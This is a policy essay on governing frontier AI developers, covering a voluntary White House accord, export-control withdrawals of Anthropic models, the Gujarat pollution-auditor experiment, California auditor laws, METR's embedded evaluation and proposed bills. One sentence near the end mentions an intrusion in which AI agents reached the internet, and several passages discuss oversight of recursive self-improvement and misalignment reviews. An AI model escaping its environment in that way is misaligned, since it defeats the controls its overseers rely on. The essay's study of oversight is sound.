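On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

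Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains the accord's wording. Each company promises controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

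The controls apply during training as well as after release. This is an advantage over the European Act, which may not cover unreleased research models.

The accord specifies no penalty, deadline or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Ignoring the accord would not itself break any law, but a company that falsely told customers it was complying might break the laws against deceiving consumers, which California is already using against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission enforces such laws at the federal level, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

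### Three lines in a bank, four layers in an AI company

The accord resembles the three lines model that many banks use. The staff who make loans or trades are responsible for the risks they take. A separate risk and compliance department sets limits and checks that those staff keep to them. Internal auditors then examine both groups and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2022), which promotes the model, stressed in a letter to the OECD that internal audit must be independent of management and is a different job from external audit.

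| Layer in the accord | Nearest equivalent in a bank | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | The staff who take risks and the limits they work under | How strict the controls must be |
| Internal team | The risk and compliance department and the internal auditors | Whether these are separate, and whether the team is independent of management |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | The external auditor | Who qualifies, what they may see and how often they check |
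| Board committee | The board's risk or audit committee | Whether it can stop a release |
| None | The government supervisor | Who acts if all the layers fail |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes four choices that determine how useful an internal audit is: what the auditors examine, whether they are employees or contractors, how often they work, and how much confidential information they see. The accord addresses only the first. Under it, auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", although the paper finds that auditing the models themselves gives the most direct insight.

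The company also sets its own safety limits. Suppose Larch signs the accord and then raises its biology threshold from twice the normal success rate to five times. The internal team confirms that sixty volunteers took the test, the outside auditor agrees, and the board committee receives two clean reports. All four layers have worked without anyone having to ask whether five times is too high. A bank's auditors can also fail to question a limit, but a bank has a supervisor who can reject it.

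The three-lines model has a poor record even with a supervisor. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards found that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The lines had blurred, and the staff who earned the revenue had more status than those who checked them. Bear Stearns had the same problem when its risk managers sat close to the traders. At an AI developer, the team that checks the controls would have to challenge the people who build the models, and the accord does not protect it for doing so.

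### Will the promises change anything?

Coglianese and Lazer's model includes two penalties, one for not planning and one for not following the plan. The accord imposes neither, whereas Massachusetts fined factories that wrote no plan. Signatories will therefore do only what they would have done anyway and what they must do to protect their reputations.

Trump thinks reputation will be enough. He told reporters that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong and that "they're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But Larch cannot see whether a rival's internal team has any authority. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on a similar idea, and its members cut pollution more slowly than companies outside it. The accord improves on the early version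 of that programme by requiring an outside auditor, but it includes no commitment to share the auditor's findings outside the company.

Trump also argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. This is the usual reason for leaving details to the companies, and there is some truth in it. But it is an odd defence of this accord, since one of the four promises is to let an outsider inspect.

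The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, gave a better argument when he told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that agreement on legislation was elusive. If Congress can't pass a law, a promise may be the best thing available. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

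The accord could still matter for companies that started with weak safety processes. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks in 2025, seven got zero for internal audit. If one of those seven set up an independent audit team and could trace the decision to the accord, that would be good evidence that the accord mattered. Signing may have changed nothing for a developer that already had outside evaluators and a safety committee on its board.

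There is little public evidence yet of what the companies have done to carry out the accord. In the days after the signing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in an interview quoted by Duball that the signatories would have to make the commitments more specific. The accord also commits them to meet regularly and write standards, so a published standard with dates and named auditors would be a sign of progress. Making more promises is much easier than giving an auditor access to a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia made some in December, when they joined the ten Dumfries House Principles, a separate voluntary set that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

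### Who wrote the accord

Gold (2026) reported for Semafor, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to the accord. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text. Stan (2026) summarises the Semafor and Politico reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

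*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already described this kind of influence, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that such influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record the experts' impressions, so they cannot establish how often a company's influence changed a decision.

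In August 2026 the White House was considering a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and can fine them. When Trump phoned him, Zuckerberg objected, according to a Business Insider report that appears in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He did not ask Trump to abandon the plan, but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either of the two designs then under discussion. About six weeks after the call, Trump signed a text that Zuckerberg had drafted, which did not include a regulator.

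I think this is strong evidence that a regulated company set the agenda, but weaker evidence that it changed the result. Trump had already resisted new AI safety rules, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so he may have accepted the draft because it matched his views.

The content of the accord is only partly suspicious. Each of the four layers has an obvious safety purpose, and a careful official might have chosen the same ones. It is harder to defend the omission of a deadline for appointing an auditor, or of a duty to publish a summary of the auditor's findings. Either would have placed some burden on the companies without hindering their research, and nobody has given a safety reason for leaving them out.

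The greater risk of capture comes later, if Congress starts from the accord's text, because the industry will then have written the first draft of the statute. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies had a reason to get a draft ready, because by early October their leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress (Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). Democrats won both houses in November, and members of Congress have since proposed much stricter bills. The accord will have led to capture if legislators treat its four layers as sufficient, but it will have been a useful start if they keep the layers and add a supervisor and penalties over the companies' objections.

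### Early access for the government

The federal government had also been arranging to see models before release. On May 5, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers may give officials versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This access is valuable because an official who tests only the version that customers use cannot tell whether a model is unable to help with a pathogen or merely refuses to.

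On June 2, Trump signed an executive order calling for a broader voluntary framework, under which the government could access the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places it in a series of measures that mostly remove rules, including an earlier order against differing state AI laws.

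The arrangement was cooperative and gave federal officials better access than California's officials have. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal of two models.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9. On June 12 it received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

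The order relied on export control law, which lets the government restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under American law, a transfer to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the letter could cover foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices. The stated concern was therefore who could use the models. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on July 1. The order was about users' nationality, but this outcome suggests that officials cared more about what the models would do for users, and that they used export law because it was the strongest power they had.

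Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may be right, but the facts also fit a simpler explanation, that officials wanted better safeguards and ended the restriction once they got them. Either way, the order led a developer to withdraw two products within days and change its protections before selling them again, which no framework law has yet achieved. It is less clear how much safer this made anyone, because that depends on how good the new safeguards were and whether rivals' models offered the same help without them.

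### Licensing without a licence

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that the accord and the order together amount to a licensing system in practice. Besides Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no statute required it to agree.

Suppose a company, Larch, expects its new model to earn $10 million a day, and an official asks it to wait three days. Waiting would cost $30 million. Larch sees a 20% chance that if it refuses, the government will force the model off the market for 19 days, as it did with Anthropic's. That would cost $190 million, so the expected cost of refusing is $38 million. Larch waits because that costs less. Once the government has used its power, the risk that it will do so again can be enough to make a company comply with a request.

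Officials may use export controls this way again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said they could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His justification, that "you can't give models the control over humans", has little to do with exports.

The comparison with licensing is fair, with two reservations. First, the power depends partly on companies being unable to verify their users' nationality. A company that could do so might obey an export order and keep selling to Americans. Second, a licensing law would normally give applicants more protection by defining which products need a licence, setting a deadline for the decision, and allowing appeals. Developers also had little past practice from which to predict the next order. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security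 Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system.

### Rules that nobody outside can read

The government has not published the framework for early access. In September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accept that officials may need to keep some parts secret. They warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could favour those companies' models over those of smaller and open-source developers, and could lead to capture. In November, The Information reported that the administration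 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Keeping the exact tests secret is defensible, because a developer could train its model to do well on published tests, and a foreign government would learn from them which capabilities worry American intelligence agencies. These reasons do not justify withholding which models the framework applies to, how long a review may take, or who makes the decision. Conner writes that outsiders do not know which models are covered or even who has seen the framework.

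Hidden criteria could distort safety work. If Larch doesn't know what triggers an order, it will try to avoid attracting attention, and a frank report that its new model is unusually good at hacking could easily attract it. Larch might test less or describe the results more cautiously. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this since June, but it would be hard to detect because readers can't tell what a safety report has left out.

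Two other distortions follow more directly from the use of export law. A ban on access by foreign nationals can exclude a company's own researchers, including those who find and fix a model's dangerous behaviour. Conner notes that outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies able to test American models well, could lose access to them before release.

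Favouritism differs from capture by the industry because companies would be its victims. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models, and in October Michael said, in Stan's paraphrase, that Anthropic's return was "off the table". A company in that position could reasonably suspect that the June order was a punishment.

There is little evidence of favouritism. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model in the same month, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes critics attacking both restrictions. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. The models may have differed in danger, one company may have been quicker to cooperate, or officials may have liked one company better. Someone who knew which capability triggered each intervention could compare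 the two models and find out. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can prove whether Anthropic was treated fairly.

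## Outside auditors and standards set by the state

Officials could publish standards for frontier developers and have outside auditors check whether the companies meet them. But an audit is worth little if a company can choose an auditor who will approve whatever it does. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

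Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for false reports.

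These safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

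The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges':

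score for a pollutant = (auditor's reading − college's reading) ÷ standard deviation of the colleges' readings

Suppose a dye works is allowed to release up to 100 units of some pollutant and the auditor reports 98. Ten days later a college measures 118. If the colleges' readings have a standard deviation of 40, the auditor scores −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores across pollutants, so honest errors in both directions tended to cancel out, but consistent underreporting did not. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

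In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut that to about 6%. Some audit firms worked in both groups of factories at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the factories that had not chosen them. So the false reports came mostly from the incentives, not from a few dishonest firms.

Emissions also fell at the factories with assigned auditors. About six months after the last audits, they were lower by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. Gujarat's officials could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and they kept the harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits would presumably have done much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

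Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the arrangement contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Separating the effects would have required other groups with only assigned auditors or only repeat visits. They found some evidence outside the randomised comparison that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also had reasons to expect the parts to depend on one another. Auditors known for leniency would win business if factories still chose them, even with occasional repeat visits. Without those visits, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe without measuring anything.

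### California's register of auditors

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

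In the version of the verification bill that a California Assembly committee analysed, a state commission would write the standards that auditors apply. Minimum standards would cover compliance with the law, and advanced standards would cover systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would also decide which auditors qualify as verification organisations and could suspend or remove an auditor from the register.

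Gujarat also had a register of auditors. The state certified them, limited how long they could stay with one client and threatened to strike them off, but more than a quarter of audits were still false. A package of measures that addressed four questions changed the auditors' behaviour.

| | Gujarat's ordinary system | Gujarat's experiment | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | Probably the developer, from those the state has approved |
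| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Probably the developer |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeat a fifth of the readings | The state, under procedures it has still to write |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | The factory, by hiring another, or the regulator | The regulator, but not the factory | The state, and probably the developer, by hiring another |

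If developers choose and pay their own auditors, California will have copied the arrangement that failed. The standards for independence could rule out the worst conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in the client, but an auditor without shares would still want the client's business next year. The state could solve this without a new theory of AI safety by charging each large developer a levy, paying the auditors from it, and assigning them at random after excluding any with a conflict of interest.

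Repeat checks would be harder to copy. A college that returns to a factory ten days later measures the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A university laboratory that repeated Larch's biology test would need sixty new volunteers. Its result might differ by chance from the original eleven successes against four, so one mismatch would prove little. Officials would have to collect many repeated tests for each auditor and check whether the results regularly favour the client, which could take years with only a handful of developers. They could speed this up with many repeats of tests that don't involve volunteers, such as automated attacks on the biology filter.

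The auditor also has no legal limit to compare the result with. In Gujarat, the law limited how much a factory could emit, whereas Larch's own framework would set the level at which an honestly audited result was too high.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised California on its latest recommendations, would give private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules, test the models and compete for clients. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

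The argument for private regulators starts from governments' lack of knowledge about frontier models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, writes that the only people who could answer some of the most important questions about these models work for the companies and are bound to secrecy. Outside researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will behave, but nobody outside the companies can reproduce the largest models. Private regulators could attract investment in better tests and pay salaries that governments can't. Competition would reward the regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

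But a developer might prefer a regulator that is merely easier to please. Suppose Larch expects to earn $10 million a day from its new model. One regulator takes twelve days to test it and a laxer one takes two. Larch would earn $100 million more by choosing the laxer regulator, which could therefore charge far more than its rival and still win the contract. Audit prices in Gujarat fell below the cost of taking samples because clients were buying a favourable report. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

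Defenders of regulatory markets can answer that the government would withdraw the lax regulator's licence. That would work for a danger the government can measure, such as pollution, since a regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit would soon stand out. The answer is much less convincing for catastrophes, because all the private regulators could have perfect records for ten years whether or not they had done their jobs.

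The government would have to judge the regulators by something that happens more often. It could hire outside teams to attack safeguards that each regulator had approved and publish how many failed. This takes expertise, which the proposal was supposed to reduce the need for, but far less than supervising every developer directly. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings. If a government can't check even a sample like that, regulatory markets would probably give developers a choice of lenient regulators.

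### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

So far, outside evaluators have worked inside frontier developers on terms the companies agreed to, without a licence or legal mandate. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most thorough public example. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and no other compensation.

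METR had wide access. Its list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included measures of training, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

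The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

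The private version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) differed noticeably from the public one. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

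Gujarat's auditors also tended to report results just under the limit, but they made those results up, whereas Anthropic's sentence matched its central estimate and left out the uncertainty. Readers of the public report could not have known about that uncertainty, which mattered because the company's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

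Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not accept METR's point about July. METR had contradicted Anthropic on a question Anthropic would have preferred to answer alone, and Anthropic then moved toward METR's position, though it may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

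Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The public version omits most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have helped test promises about safety spending, and an evaluator with a legal mandate could have insisted on it.

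### How independent an invited evaluator can be

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier developer and compared them to bank supervisors. The comparison makes the evaluators sound stronger than they are, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Even bank supervisors have missed serious problems.

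METR disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Working unpaid removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but an evaluator still depends on the company if it needs the company's permission to do its job.

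METR's record, however, doesn't look like a captured auditor's. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. By November, METR had publicly disagreed with the same client twice without losing its access.

Anthropic had even widened that access. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could then edit it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic promised employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and announced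 that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the company can still require some redactions.

Gyges is right about METR's authority but too pessimistic about what METR can find out. An evaluator that needs an invitation can embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but it can do little about a company that refuses to invite anybody, which is likely the one that most needs evaluating.

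### A public standard beneath the company's own

On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for AI developers. Independent testing would be mandatory at every stage, including training. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would no longer decide alone what SB 53's duty to follow a framework requires of them.

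On December 7, California legislators introduced two bills based on the recommendations. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both, describes AB 1 in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. It would also make frontier developers let evaluators in, whereas SB 813 and AB 1405 determine who may call themselves an auditor or verification organisation. Legislators would do well to specify in the bill who picks and pays the evaluators, which Gujarat got wrong.

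SB 27 goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer may use for AI research, set a minimum for safety and security spending, and make developers wait before using a new model for research. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow. This is the most direct kind of command-and-control regulation, and it would slow companies down even if their safety work was excellent, which supporters consider the purpose. Officials can probably check a limit on computing from records more easily than they can check a claim about what a model might do. But a developer could label capabilities research as safety research, and someone would then have to judge the difference.

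There are also three federal proposals, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most in what happens before a model is blocked.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
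|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | The developer | Nobody routinely | Nobody under the Act |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | The state, for auditors and their assessments | Approved private auditors | Not their main purpose; the state can remove an auditor |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | The state, as a minimum | Independent testers | The state, in an emergency |
| AB 1 | Proposal | The developer, under tougher state requirements | Embedded evaluators | The state, in an emergency |
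| SB 27 | Proposal | The state, for computing, spending and speed | The state, partly through monthly reports | The state, by limiting further progress |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | No binding federal safety standard | Federal evaluations | The federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | The federal government, through its approvals | Federal evaluations | The federal regulator, by refusing approval |
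| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The federal government, which could also limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies | The federal regulator |

The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model even without binding standards defining which models are unacceptable. That is flexible, but developers could find the officials' decisions as hard to predict as the export order against Anthropic. The MONITOR Act would give companies a clearer decision, because they would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But approval at release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, since the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Evaluators inside the company, as in AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act, might have noticed that agents were reaching the internet in May.

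Hadfield suggests another way to stop a model. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and disclose what they knew about the risks. Businesses that bought access would have to check the registration, much as an employer checks that a new worker may legally work in the country. If officials suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, so enforcement would not depend on the developer alone. Registration would do little about a dangerous model that the developer used only internally, unless the duty to check also covered internal use.

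### Objections to public standards

Governments may not find enough people who can judge frontier models. Europe's safety chapter was written for 5 to 15 developers. If each had six evaluators, as Anthropic now does, that would take 30 to 90 people, and the AI Office's whole evaluation unit has 36. But that is a small number for a government willing to pay, and METR reached important conclusions with fewer than three full-time staff. Pay matters more than headcount, because developers recruit from the same small group. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed would help, though it would deter some good candidates.

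Companies object that deeper inspection puts secrets at risk. Anthropic points out that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, and a regulator's archive would certainly attract foreign spies. These risks are a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not to let the company choose what is withheld. Tax offices see confidential accounts without publishing them, and Hadfield would treat disclosures about models the same way. In case an official is careless or captured by the industry, a second evaluator could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Employees would also need protection when they talk to the official or the evaluator, since OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators.

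Speed is a more serious problem. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November, when the company had newer ones. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for eighteen months, and if progress continued at twice its former rate, as much would happen in that time as in three years at the old pace. Evaluators who stay inside the company can follow each model as it develops instead of starting every review from scratch. An emergency power also works faster than a lawsuit, as the nineteen-day withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. But METR's evaluators needed eleven weeks to agree on what they had seen, and neither approach helps much if agreement takes weeks.

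It may also be too early to write tests into law. Benchmarks become too easy, developers learn to train for them, and a statute that named Larch's biology test would still require it after every model had passed the threshold. A low legal minimum can also weaken good practice. Microsoft, for example, cited its legal obligations when it began reviewing its framework once a year instead of twice. Schuett and colleagues would therefore begin with principles and add rules as experience grows.

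However, the state can set a minimum without choosing a permanent test. It could require an outside team to repeat a developer's most important tests on a version of the model without refusals, and let a technical body replace the tests each year. It could keep the exact questions secret so that developers could not prepare for them, just as Gujarat's colleges did not announce their visits. It could also require strong security for the weights of any model above a certain size, whatever the tests show. Like minimum capital requirements for banks, this would sometimes burden a company whose own estimate was right, but it would protect the public when the estimate was wrong. Legislators could give any more specific rule an expiry date, so that officials would have to show every two years or so that the test still measured something dangerous.
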